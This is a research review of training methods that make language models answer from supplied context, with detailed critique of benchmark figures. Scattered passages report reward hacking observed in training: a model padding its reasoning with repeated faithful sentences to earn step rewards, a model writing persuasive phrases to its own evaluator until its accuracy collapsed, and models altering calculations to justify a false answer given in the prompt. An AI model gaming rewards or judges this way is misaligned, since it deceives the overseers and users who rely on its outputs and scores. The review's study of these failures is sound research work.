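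The researchers tested whether unfaithful reasoning can do harm even when it reaches the right answer. They took correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that exploited the faulty steps. The DeepSeek model answered 59.5% of these unfaithfully and Qwen3-1.7B 48.8%. However, GPT-5.2 wrote five candidates for each item, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. They also had no comparison set of equally tricky questions built from faithful steps. The result shows that there are questions on which the same mistake produces a wrong answer, but not how often users would ask them.

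### Rewarding each step

In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, adding the step reward to the answer reward improved every score at every model size. As rated by the two judges, the share of faithful steps rose by 11.0 and 9.3 points in the 1.7B model, 1.0 and 0.6 in the 4B model, and 3.0 and 2.3 in the 8B model. The 4B and 8B models gained less than two points over their untrained versions.

These figures provide little evidence about transfer, because the researchers trained and tested on the same four datasets. The reward and the final scores also came from related models. The model that scored steps during training was a Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on labels from three larger models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one from the Gemma 4 family. One of the three, Qwen3.5-27B, was also a grading judge, and the other judge was a Gemma 4 model. Any mistake these models share would affect both the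 reward and the final score. The benchmark's human labels measure how well models detect errors, and the researchers did not use them to grade the trained models' reasoning.

FaithRL also rewards steps, but it adds a way of finding where a response goes wrong. (Another paper from the same year, *FaithRL* (2026), uses the name for a different method, which it tests on mathematics problems.) The version by Nie and colleagues works as follows:

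1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. HHEM-2.1, Vectara's hallucination detector, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the context.
2. If a sentence is unfaithful, a program cuts the reasoning just before it, and the model continues again from there. Both versions stay in the group. The researchers call this truncated resampling.
3. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each faithful sentence of the reasoning gets +1 and each unfaithful one −1, less penalties for repetition.

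Suppose the original version ends in a wrong answer and earns −1 throughout, while the revised version is correct and faithful and earns +1. The opening they share then has an average reward of 0, while the old continuation gets −1 and the new one gets +1. This concentrates the training signal on the part after the cut. Ordinary GRPO would also penalize the faithful opening of the wrong response.

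The repetition penalties exist because the model learned to exploit the step reward. One question asked which film had the director who was born earlier, *Wild City* or *Codine*. The DeepSeek model wrote paragraph after paragraph restating that Ringo Lam directed one and Henri Colpi the other, and never compared their birth dates. Almost every sentence was faithful, so it earned a reward. The fix deducts 0.2 each time the reasoning returns to the same earlier sentence. The step reward in *GRACE* has no such deduction. A response with three faithful steps out of four earns 0.75 for its steps, and adding four accurate restatements would raise this to 0.875.

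Resampling seems to matter most. Without it, the DeepSeek model's answer faithfulness dropped from 79.8% to 67.2%, about where it was before training. With the full method, the share of unfaithful sentences in its reasoning on NewsQA fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for questions it answered correctly. The benefit to a stronger model's answers is much less clear. Qwen3-1.7B reached 91.5% faithfulness with FaithRL and 91.3% when trained to imitate a larger model instead, although its F1 was seven points higher with FaithRL.

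HHEM-2.1, which provided the training rewards, is a small dedicated detector, while Qwen3-32B, which graded the results, is a general language model. The researchers also tried Qwen3-8B as the rewarding judge. If using two judges from the same family inflated the scores, training with Qwen3-8B should have produced higher scores than training with HHEM-2.1, but it produced lower scores for all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, faithfulness was 83.4% with Qwen3-8B as the rewarding judge and 91.5% with HHEM-2.1.

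Four of the five test datasets were not in the training data, so the gains transferred to new text, but all five consist of short questions about supplied passages. The DeepSeek model also improved from 75.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is evidence of better reasoning in general, since these problems include no document that could conflict with the model's memory.

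*EvidenceRL* (2026) reports a trade-off between correctness and grounding in medical diagnosis. It scores grounding, or how well the evidence supports each diagnosis, and adds this score to a reward for correctness. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition raised grounding from 0.564 to 0.770 and lowered diagnostic F1 from 0.575 to 0.545. Grounding also rose in two Gemma 3 models, from 0.394 to 0.540 and from 0.258 to 0.380. SFT left the Gemma models' grounding at 0.021 and 0.003, far lower than with the correctness reward alone. The scores moved in the same direction under a second evaluator, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned to exploit the first evaluator's errors, though the two evaluators could share some errors.

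### From short checkable answers to long ones

Judges are unnecessary if a program can check the answer and the model can't reach it from memory. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, built a method called CANOE around such questions. They took facts from Wikidata, for example that Super Mario originated in Japan, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. The answer comes from the database, so nobody has to label it. The 10,000 training items are of four kinds:

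- In 2,000 straightforward items, the passage states the answer.
- In 2,000 reasoning items, the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts.
- In 1,000 "inconsistent" items, the program mixes passages from up to three questions in random order. The passages are about different facts and needn't contradict each other, unlike the inconsistent items in FaithEval.
- In 5,000 counterfactual items, a similar but wrong entity replaces the answer in any of the three formats above.

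After ordinary GRPO that rewarded only the short answers to these items, Llama-3-8B copied phrases from the text whatever the task was. Asked to simplify a passage about the first Pokémon games, it replied "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". Asked to summarize an article about a comedy club, it replied "Comedy clubs". Such fragments contain almost nothing that a detector could flag as unsupported, so Si and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for this model. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3% before training to 23.5% after.

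Their solution, Dual-GRPO, has the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The total reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- **Accuracy:** the short answer exactly matches the reference.
- **Proxy:** the program replaces the passage with the model's own long answer and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns the point if the model can now give the correct short answer.
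- **Format:** the response has the required sections.

The proxy reward checks only whether the long answer conveys the key fact. A long answer that correctly said Japan but added a release date that isn't in the passage would still earn the point. When the passage is true, the model might also recall Japan without using the long answer. The counterfactual items make this less likely.

The next table gives percentage scores on all 11 test datasets before and after training. For the first eight, the score is the share of responses that contain the reference answer. For the last three, it is the share in which MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, found no unsupported statement.

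| Dataset and task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, counterfactual passages | 58.2 → 80.9 | 61.0 → 75.2 | 47.3 → 87.4 |
| FiQA, the same questions with true passages | 59.3 → 84.9 | 68.4 → 83.5 | 61.4 → 88.5 |
| CNQ, web questions with altered passages | 45.2 → 73.4 | 68.2 → 76.4 | 64.3 → 84.2 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual science | 52.0 → 74.6 | 56.1 → 70.5 | 51.6 → 67.4 |
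| HotpotQA, retrieved passages | 18.2 → 23.3 | 17.6 → 22.6 | 21.7 → 25.7 |
| Natural Questions, retrieved passages | 40.3 → 46.9 | 42.3 → 47.4 | 48.0 → 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, retrieved passages | 60.2 → 67.3 | 62.3 → 65.7 | 69.3 → 71.7 |
| WebQSP, retrieved passages | 60.4 → 69.3 | 58.8 → 65.0 | 65.7 → 69.3 |
| XSum, summaries of news articles | 64.2 → 74.4 | 63.4 → 72.4 | 68.2 → 75.7 |
| WikiLarge, text simplification | 77.1 → 84.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 | 82.3 → 91.1 |
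| CLAPNQ, long answers to questions | 58.5 → 64.9 | 61.2 → 65.2 | 63.4 → 68.4 |

Every score rose. The headline average gain of 22.6 points for Llama-3-8B somewhat overstates the improvement because it uses exact match for most of the short-answer tasks. Exact match on FiQA rose from 11.4 to 82.7%, largely because the trained model puts its short answer in a separate section, and FiQA alone accounts for almost nine of the 22.6 points. The average gain is 16.2 points with the scores in the table, or 13.7 if all 11 datasets count equally. The trained models also had higher average scores than GPT-4o and o1, but those models are long out of date.

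The test tasks vary greatly in how closely they resemble the training data. ConFiQA is very close, because Si and colleagues used the same 41 kinds of relation as its creators and chose popular entities in the same way. FaithEval's science questions are much less similar, so gains of 14 to 23 points there are better evidence of transfer. Summarization and simplification are less similar still, because the training data contained neither task. Those results are also more convincing because MiniCheck played no part in the reward. However, about a quarter of the trained Llama model's summaries still contained an unsupported statement.

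The gains extended to Chinese, although the training data were in English. Training raised the Llama model's score from 42.2% to 65.2% on a Chinese meeting-summary test, and by 8 and 10 points on two Chinese question-answering tests. GPT-4o graded these tests and had also written the training passages, but it did not score responses during training.

Si and colleagues also trained the same models with two of the earlier methods, which gives a rare outside test of Context-DPO. Context-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's score from 58.2 to 72.9% on ConFiQA, the method's own benchmark, but lowered it from 52.0 to 37.5% on FaithEval. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with its FaithEval score falling from 56.1 to 45.7%. Learning to accept swapped names apparently did not teach these models to follow other kinds of false passage, and may have made them worse at it.

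SFT on CANOE's 10,000 items had similar limits. It raised Llama-3-8B to 70.3% on ConFiQA, nearly matching Context-DPO. This adds to the doubt about Bi and colleagues' finding that SFT barely works. But SFT also lowered the FaithEval score to 43.0% and more than halved the average on the four retrieval datasets, from 44.8% to 21.0%. Reinforcement learning on the same items improved all of these scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because CANOE's models also use a different prompt from the baselines, and they reason and write a long answer before the short one.

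Training without false passages still produced about three quarters of the improvement. When the researchers replaced all the counterfactual items with true ones, Llama-3-8B averaged 67.8% on the short-answer tasks, compared with 73.1% with the full data and 51.9% before training.

### Asking the model whether the context supports its answer

Many tasks have no short answer that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) introduces RLME, a method that instead rewards a model according to an evaluator's answers to general questions about its output. The evaluator reads the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as whether the context supports the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "yes", so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and 0.1 gives −2.30. The evaluator can be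 the model under training, as it was in the paper's test of context faithfulness.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 1,600 questions from eight reading datasets and tested on 300 of FaithEval's counterfactual items. Accuracy was 28.2% before training, 61.8% after training with only an exact-match reward, and 70.4% when the reward also included an evaluator's judgments.

Exact match alone therefore accounts for about 80% of the total improvement. Some of that gain probably comes from learning to answer questions in the required form, since the model was pretrained without instruction tuning and its score on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose, from 46.2% to 78.0%. The evaluator adds the remaining 8.6 points, roughly twice the standard error for a test of this size.

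None of the training questions came from FaithEval, so the improvement did transfer to new questions. But the training and test prompts contained the same instruction to rely only on the context, even where it seems implausible. A model could have learned to obey that instruction and might do less well without it. Rentschler and Roberts also describe the improvement as obtained without labels, but the exact-match reward needs reference answers, and one of the three questions put to the evaluator includes the correct answer and asks whether the response matches it.

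Average accuracy on the original reading tasks fell from 62.1% with the exact-match reward alone to 57.0% with both rewards. Most of the loss was on DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the evaluator may have penalized answers that the passage implies but doesn't state.

FaithEval uses string matching, so a trained model can't raise its score by persuading a lenient judge, but it can raise its reward that way during training. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base learned only from its own verdicts on whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true answers, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started writing phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different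 models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely did.

The wording of the evaluator's question can reverse how a model treats a false statement in its prompt. In another experiment, the researchers put the correct answer in each training prompt and a random answer in each test prompt. Models rewarded for correctness learned to justify whatever answer the prompt gave. One twice calculated a total of 366 downloads, then changed a figure to reach the 540 given in the prompt. When the evaluator was asked instead whether the solution followed logically, the model ignored most of the false hints and got over 80% of the problems right. The FaithEval experiment rewarded the opposite behaviour, accepting implausible statements because they were in the context.

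### Rewards when the evidence is missing

CANOE and the FaithRL method of Nie and colleagues reward a model no more for saying "I don't know" than for giving a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such rewards cause over-answering. All of CANOE's training passages contain the answer, so its training includes no cases where the model should decline.

CANOE's tests are also poorly suited to detecting the problem. In the four retrieval datasets, the passages sometimes lack the answer, but a response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, even if the model drew it from memory. One question from CLAPNQ was what Greeks say when they break plates. The original Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. The trained model pointed to a sitcom episode in which a character shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested that this might be a Greek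 custom. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement. The inference is reasonable and the model hedged it, but a user who wanted only what the text establishes might prefer the original model's reply.

A reward can score the decision to answer separately from the answer itself. *GRACE* (2026), a training method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, first checks whether the model chose correctly between answering from quoted evidence and taking a path for cases where evidence is missing. A wrong choice receives credit only for correct formatting. If the model rightly chose to use evidence, its reward increases with how closely its quotation and answer match the reference versions. A model that recognizes that the evidence is missing therefore receives more reward than one that guesses.

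## Nine training recipes compared from one starting model

The training experiments so far used different models, data and tests, so it is hard to tell whether one training method works better than another. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) reduced this problem by training nine versions of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and comparing them on the same facts. They repeated the main comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and tested only DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also looked inside the models to see whether training had built a new way of using context or strengthened an existing one.

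### Testing only facts the model knows

To leave out facts that the model didn't know, Gupta and Gupta used a test in two passes. It draws on CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives. In the first pass, the model completes a sentence with no context, such as "The capital of Poland is". Of 4,000 facts, the untrained 1.5B model knew 1,089, and the researchers used that fixed list for all nine versions. In the second pass, the prompt states something false and then repeats the opening: "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". A program checks whether the continuation contains the context's answer or the memorized one. The main score is

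update rate = context answers / (context answers + memorized answers)

If a model gives the context's answer for 45 of 100 facts, the memorized answer for 30 and something else for 25, its update rate is 45/75, or 60%, because the 25 other answers don't count. If 15 of the memorized answers were replaced by irrelevant text, the rate would rise to 45/60, or 75%, although the model would still give the context's answer for only 45 facts.

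The string matching is fairly unreliable. When Qwen2.5-14B judged 400 outputs, it gave the same label as the program for 65.2% of them. Some labels would match by chance, so the researchers also report kappa, which is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.507, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement. One of the researchers then labelled 100 outputs without seeing either automatic label, and agreed with the judge on 78 and with the program on 53. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed outputs, so these figures understate the usual agreement. Still, differences between versions of a model are more reliable here than the rates.

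### What each recipe gained

The table gives update rates on CounterFact in percent. For the recipes that the researchers repeated, the last column gives the average change from the untrained model over four runs with different random seeds.

| Recipe | What the model trained on | Update rate, one run | Mean change, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO, answers | Reward for overlap with the correct answer | 56.9 | +0.6 |
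| GRPO, evidence prompt | Same reward, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5 | +1.7 |
| GRPO, citations | Extra reward for citing the right passages | 56.3 | – |
| GRPO, context benefit | Extra reward for answers that the context makes more probable | 57.7 | – |
| GRPO, conflicts | Reward for the false answer in an altered context | 56.6 | – |
| SFT, no conflicts | Ordinary examples, as a control | 58.3 | +1.9 |
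| SFT, KAFT mixture | Conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant contexts | 60.2 | +4.7 |
| SFT, conflicts | 78% conflicting and 22% ordinary examples | 62.0 | +6.3 |
| DPO | Faithful and stubborn answers from ConFiQA | 64.6 | +9.2 |

(The +1.9 comes from subtracting the published gap between the two SFT recipes, 4.4 points, from 6.3.)

The 95% confidence interval includes zero for both repeated GRPO recipes. A noisy experiment can produce such an interval even when the effect is large, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests to check whether each effect lay within a chosen range. Both effects were smaller than 4.4 points, the amount that conflict examples added to SFT.

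GRPO with the answer reward raised the model's F1 on HotpotQA, whose passages are true, from 44.2% to 56.3%. The model got better at answering from passages, but it did not follow passages that contradicted its memory any more often. The same recipe changed the update rate by −0.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and by +0.2 points in one run of Llama-3.2-3B.

The two SFT recipes, which differ by 4.4 points, give the cleanest comparison because they use the same method and the control data contains no conflicts. DPO's 2.9-point lead over SFT is harder to interpret, because more data or better data could account for it. The DPO run made three passes over 4,500 pairs, while the SFT run made two passes over 1,500 examples, and the data came from different sources. The experiment adds to the evidence against Bi and colleagues' finding that SFT on faithful answers barely works.

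### DPO on familiar and unfamiliar tests

DPO looks much stronger on ConFiQA, the benchmark that supplied its training pairs. The next table shows scores before and after DPO, in percent. The first column is the update rate on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the second is the update rate on FaithEval's counterfactual science questions, and the third is F1.

| Model | ConFiQA | FaithEval | HotpotQA |
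|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.6 → 96.4 | 68.4 → 71.6 | 44.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 → 96.1 | 62.2 → 67.3 | 56.6 → 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6 → 96.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.2 → 98.0 | 72.8 → 77.9 | Fell by 9.5 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6 → 94.2 | – | – |

In the 1.5B model, DPO closed 91% of the gap between the starting score and 100% on ConFiQA, but only 21% on CounterFact and 10% on FaithEval. A developer who tested only on ConFiQA would conclude that DPO had nearly solved the problem.

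Part of the difference may come from format. ConFiQA prompts use the model's chat template and full paragraphs, while CounterFact prompts are single sentences with no template. Scoring also matters: according to the Qwen2.5-14B judge, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the context from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA and from 45% to 61% on CounterFact. These gains of 24 and 16 points are much closer together than the update rates suggest, although each figure is based on only part of the 400 judged outputs.

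The FaithEval gains also conflict with an earlier finding by Si and colleagues that Context-DPO lowered accuracy on FaithEval by 10 to 14 points. They used larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and counted every question, whereas the update rate leaves out facts the model didn't know and answers that match neither source. DPO could therefore raise a model's update rate while making it choose irrelevant options more often, but neither study tested this.

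The drops on HotpotQA matter because reading true passages is the more common use. The TruthfulQA check by Bi and colleagues would not have detected them, since it gave the models no passages.

### Why GRPO gained so little

Four of the five GRPO recipes used true passages, where the model could also earn a reward by answering correctly from memory. That can't explain why the fifth, which was trained on conflicts, gained only 0.8 points (in a single run), because it rewarded the behaviour that the test measures.

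Gupta and Gupta examined another explanation, that the model rarely produced answers worth reinforcing. For 61.3% of the training items, all eight sampled answers earned the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. The answer given in the context appeared among the eight samples for only 38.0% of items.

They tried to fix this with a warm start, a short round of SFT on 200 examples before GRPO. The context's answer then appeared for 45.3% of items, and the update rate rose by 2.3 points. But the share of items with identical rewards stayed at about 62%, and the GRPO that followed added only 0.1 points. Because the warm start didn't remove the suspected obstacle, the experiment doesn't show how GRPO would perform without it. A shortage of useful items also can't be the whole explanation, because training with the answer-reward recipe raised HotpotQA scores by 12 points.

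Other researchers have obtained large gains from reinforcement learning with different data and rewards. For example, even ordinary GRPO on Si and colleagues' CANOE training items raised Llama-3-8B's average on short-answer tests from 51.9% to 66.6%. Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested and say it does not cover synthetic data with tailored rewards.

GRPO sometimes beats DPO. *EvidenceRL*, whose GRPO reward includes grounding, compares the two on medical diagnosis. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Gupta and Gupta used, average grounding rose from 0.453 to 0.624 with DPO and to 0.770 with GRPO. In Gemma-3-4B, DPO did better, scoring 0.689 to GRPO's 0.540. Which algorithm does better seems to depend on the model, data and reward.

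Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) explain in *LongRLVR* why rewarding only the final answer is a weak way to teach a model to find evidence. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly only if it selects all four relevant passages, and it selects each with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. Selecting one of them then contributes to a reward only when the model has also selected the other three, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Rewarding the model for each relevant passage it selects avoids this dependence. On RULER-QA, a test with long documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8% before training, 67.8% with the answer reward alone and 80.3% with the passage reward added.

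The citation recipe of Gupta and Gupta uses a similar idea, but it gained only 0.5 points on CounterFact. That test contains one short false statement, which the model finds easily. Training a model to locate evidence may therefore do little to make it answer from that evidence rather than from memory, though a single run is only weak support for this.

### Switching off attention heads

The researchers next asked which parts of the model determine whether it answers from context or from memory. A standard method is to set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measure how much the model's answers shift between the two.

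Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed attention heads to change whether a model follows its context or its memory. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, some heads (memory heads) mainly recalled "Paris", and others (context heads) mainly retrieved "Rome" from the prompt. Removing important memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight older models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Removing context heads instead raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

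Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and listed the eight that mattered most. They repeated the search from scratch in six of the nine trained versions. Each new list shared seven or eight heads with the original, whereas two random lists of eight would share about 0.2 on average. For the 3B model, they searched four trained versions and found the same eight heads as in the original each time.

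These heads matter much more for conflict items than for recall. Removing all eight reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflict items but only 0.8% of items in a matched test of factual recall. None of them were among the eight most important heads for recall.

This is good evidence that training left the important heads in place, but it doesn't explain the gains. The two GRPO versions, which hardly improved, shared all eight heads with the starting model, while the DPO version shared seven. A head can also stay important while training changes its output. The pattern fits earlier work on a different ability, tracking which object is in which box. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes the heads responsible for this ability in Llama-7B and tests the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

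### A direction estimated before training

At each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activations for a token form a list of 1,536 numbers. Gupta and Gupta recorded this list at layer 21 of 28, at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the lists over items where the untrained model followed the context, then subtracted the average over items where it followed its memory. They call the result the grounding direction. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations should push the model towards the context, and subtracting a multiple should push it towards memory.

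In a close precursor to this idea, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey instructions either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then searched for a single direction that encoded the instruction. When they deleted the instruction and set the position along this direction by hand, the model gave both the right memorized answer and the right context answer for 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had the instructions. The direction also worked for 73% of items in the original chat model, before fine-tuning. In the purely pretrained model, it worked only when the prompt included examples of the task.

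Minder and colleagues found their direction in a fine-tuned model and then transferred it to untuned ones. Gupta and Gupta instead estimated the direction before any of their own training, then checked whether later gains depended on it. They first compared it with directions estimated in the trained models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In four trained 1.5B models, the similarity was between 0.915 and 0.984. During one DPO run, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, while the similarity was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint.

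They also changed the activations directly to test whether the direction affects behaviour, which similarity doesn't show. For these tests they counted context answers over a fixed set of ConFiQA questions instead of using the update rate, because changing activations can make a model give neither answer and the update rate leaves out such cases. In one test, leaving them out had made a fall of 16.2 points look like a fall of 4.0.

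#### Adding the direction

The untrained model followed the context on 46.7% of 137 questions, and the DPO model on 75.9%. Adding the direction to the untrained model raised its score as follows:

| Dose | Context answers | Share of DPO's gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | – | – |
| 20 | 56.9% | 35% | 0.076 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 40% | 0.170 |

KL divergence measures how much the change alters next-token probabilities. Following earlier work, the researchers set a limit of 0.1, and the largest dose they tested that stayed within it was 20. At that dose, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. With 1,000 questions in each test, both changes are within about one standard error, but the MMLU result is also consistent with a real loss of two points.

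The 35% is based on few questions. The untrained model followed the context on 64 questions, the steered model on 78 and the DPO model on 104. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the steered model's 14 extra answers are probably not due to chance, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The prompt about Bob's opinion, which Bi and colleagues used as a baseline, worked about as well, at 55.5%.

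#### Subtracting the direction

Subtraction had larger effects. The DPO model followed the context on 42.5% of questions after subtraction, compared with 70.1% after a random change of the same size. For the model trained with SFT on conflicts, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Subtraction also made DPO versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B follow the context less often, by 16 to 20 percentage points. In Llama, subtraction worked at layer 15 but not at layer 21, so the right layer has to be found separately for each model family.

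Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains from SFT and DPO depend largely on machinery the starting model already had. The subtraction results support this less directly than they might seem to, because both 1.5B models fell below the untrained model's 46.7%. Subtraction therefore suppressed context-following in general, not just the part that training had added. The dose was 50, about half the typical size of the model's activations at that point. The share of answers that matched both sources or neither was 41%, compared with 27% after the random change. The difference accounts for about half of the DPO model's lost context answers, so many of them did not turn into memorized ones.

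*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests on other tasks in which effective steering vectors were 26 to 77 times as large as the change that occurs naturally when a model does the task. Steering can therefore produce a behaviour without reproducing how the model normally arrives at it, which is a general problem for evidence from steering.

Besides the grounding direction, the researchers found a second direction that matters, which they estimated from the difference between prompts with and without context. When they pushed the model along one direction while blocking the other, the push still had a clear effect in three of four tests. Training could also have changed computations along directions that nobody measured. Every starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the mechanism formed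 during pretraining, although results from the pretrained Llama model in the earlier study suggest that part of it did.

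## Experiments that vary the training data

In Gupta and Gupta's comparison of nine recipes, the cleanest contrast was between two that used the same method on different examples. Other researchers have designed whole experiments this way, changing only the contexts to find out what a model has learned. A model can get a high training score by using its context or by picking up a cue that happens to accompany the right response. Distinguishing the two requires a test in which the cue no longer accompanies the right response.

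### Rewards for answering and abstaining

After building PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure to make training data. It covers about 4,000 questions, half multi-hop and half single-hop, with paired contexts like the benchmark's. They trained with GRPO and these rewards:

| Response | Evidence present | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
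| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

A correct answer loses a point when the evidence is missing, because the model must have guessed or remembered it. When the evidence is present, even a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention, which encourages the model to attempt an answer.

Nobody checked the training contexts by hand, although the benchmark's checkers had rejected 24% of the single-hop contexts made in the same way. Many of the "unanswerable" single-hop training examples may therefore have contained the answer, and the reward would have penalized the model for giving it.

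### When the dataset gives the answer away

It is often convenient to take answerable examples from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking all the answerable examples from the multi-hop data and all the unanswerable ones from the single-hop data. The multi-hop prompts contain several passages and the single-hop prompts contain one, so a model can always tell whether a prompt is answerable by counting the passages.

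The rewards can't discourage this. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right when the evidence is present, and half the training examples are answerable. Four possible strategies would then earn these average rewards:

| Strategy | Mismatched data | Paired data |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Always abstain | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer multi-hop prompts, abstain on single-hop ones | 0.90 | −0.05 |
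| Check whether the evidence is there | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the training data is mismatched, a model can do as well in training by using the shortcut as by reading the context, and the shortcut is probably easier to learn. Paired data prevents this by including every question both with and without its evidence, so the model has to read the context to do well.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results largely matched this prediction. Each cell below gives the percentages for over-answering, over-abstention and strict accuracy (answering correctly with the evidence and abstaining without it).

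| Training data | Multi-hop test | Single-hop test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 / 6.5 / 30.0 | 45.4 / 6.0 / 39.5 |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4 / 2.6 / 27.4 | 1.4 / 61.7 / 31.5 |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3 / 95.6 / 0.0 | 83.2 / 1.1 / 14.7 |
| Paired contexts from both sources | 18.1 / 10.6 / 61.0 | 13.7 / 7.7 / 75.3 |

Swapping the sources reversed the pattern. The model whose multi-hop training examples were all unanswerable answered no multi-hop questions correctly, although the untrained model had answered 73.8% of them correctly. Testing on more data with the same mismatch would not have revealed this, because the model would have made nearly all the right decisions on that data.

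The shortcut also carried over to ConFiQA, a dataset that was in neither half of the training data. Its passages are short single texts, like the single-hop ones. After training on answerable single-hop examples, the model over-answered on 83.2% of ConFiQA questions with true passages, the same rate as on the single-hop test. It had apparently learned something about the form of the prompt, not just the subject matter of one dataset.

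Mismatched data does not always do this much damage. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B's strict accuracy on the multi-hop test rose from 32.9% to 45.5% under one mismatched arrangement and 47.3% under the other. Its over-abstention rate on that test fell from 25.8% to 9.6% even after training on only unanswerable multi-hop examples. Paired data raised strict accuracy further, to 60.5%, and gave the highest strict accuracy for all four models on all four parts of the benchmark.

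The comparison doesn't show that the pairing itself is necessary. Paired data differs from mismatched data in two ways: the source no longer predicts the right decision, and each question appears with both contexts. An experiment could separate these differences by drawing both kinds of example from every source but using each question only once. If that worked as well as pairing, developers wouldn't need to rewrite a context for every question.

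### The share of answerable examples

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that were answerable. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four parts of PFaithBench, in percent:

| Answerable share | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 0 | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
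| 50 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| 75 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The bottom row is for a common kind of training set, such as CANOE's, in which every passage contains the answer. After this training, the model answered almost every question. On multi-hop questions without the evidence, it gave the correct answer 52.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% after balanced training. Llama-3.2-3B also answered almost every question, while Qwen3-4B over-answered on about 74% of the multi-hop and single-hop questions.

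An even split works well partly because it doesn't reward a model for always abstaining or always answering. Under the same 80% assumption as before, always abstaining earns an average of 0.5 when only a quarter of the examples are answerable, and always answering earns 0.35 when three quarters are. At an even split, neither earns more than zero.

The best share of answerable examples also depends on the rewards. In a second set of runs, a wrong answer to an answerable question lost a full point, the same as abstaining. With a quarter of the examples answerable, Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on true ConFiQA passages was 1.4%, compared with 67.0% under the original rewards. With three quarters answerable, the harsher rewards gave higher accuracy, 65.0% against 55.4%. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of data composition as robust to the choice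 of reward, but this is true only at the extremes, not for the mixtures in between.

The balanced runs do not answer the question about pairing, because the paper does not report whether they kept each question's two contexts together. On the multi-hop test, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well in its balanced run (59.1%) as in its paired run (61.0%), but Qwen3-4B scored much lower in its balanced run (46.4%) than in its paired run (60.5%).

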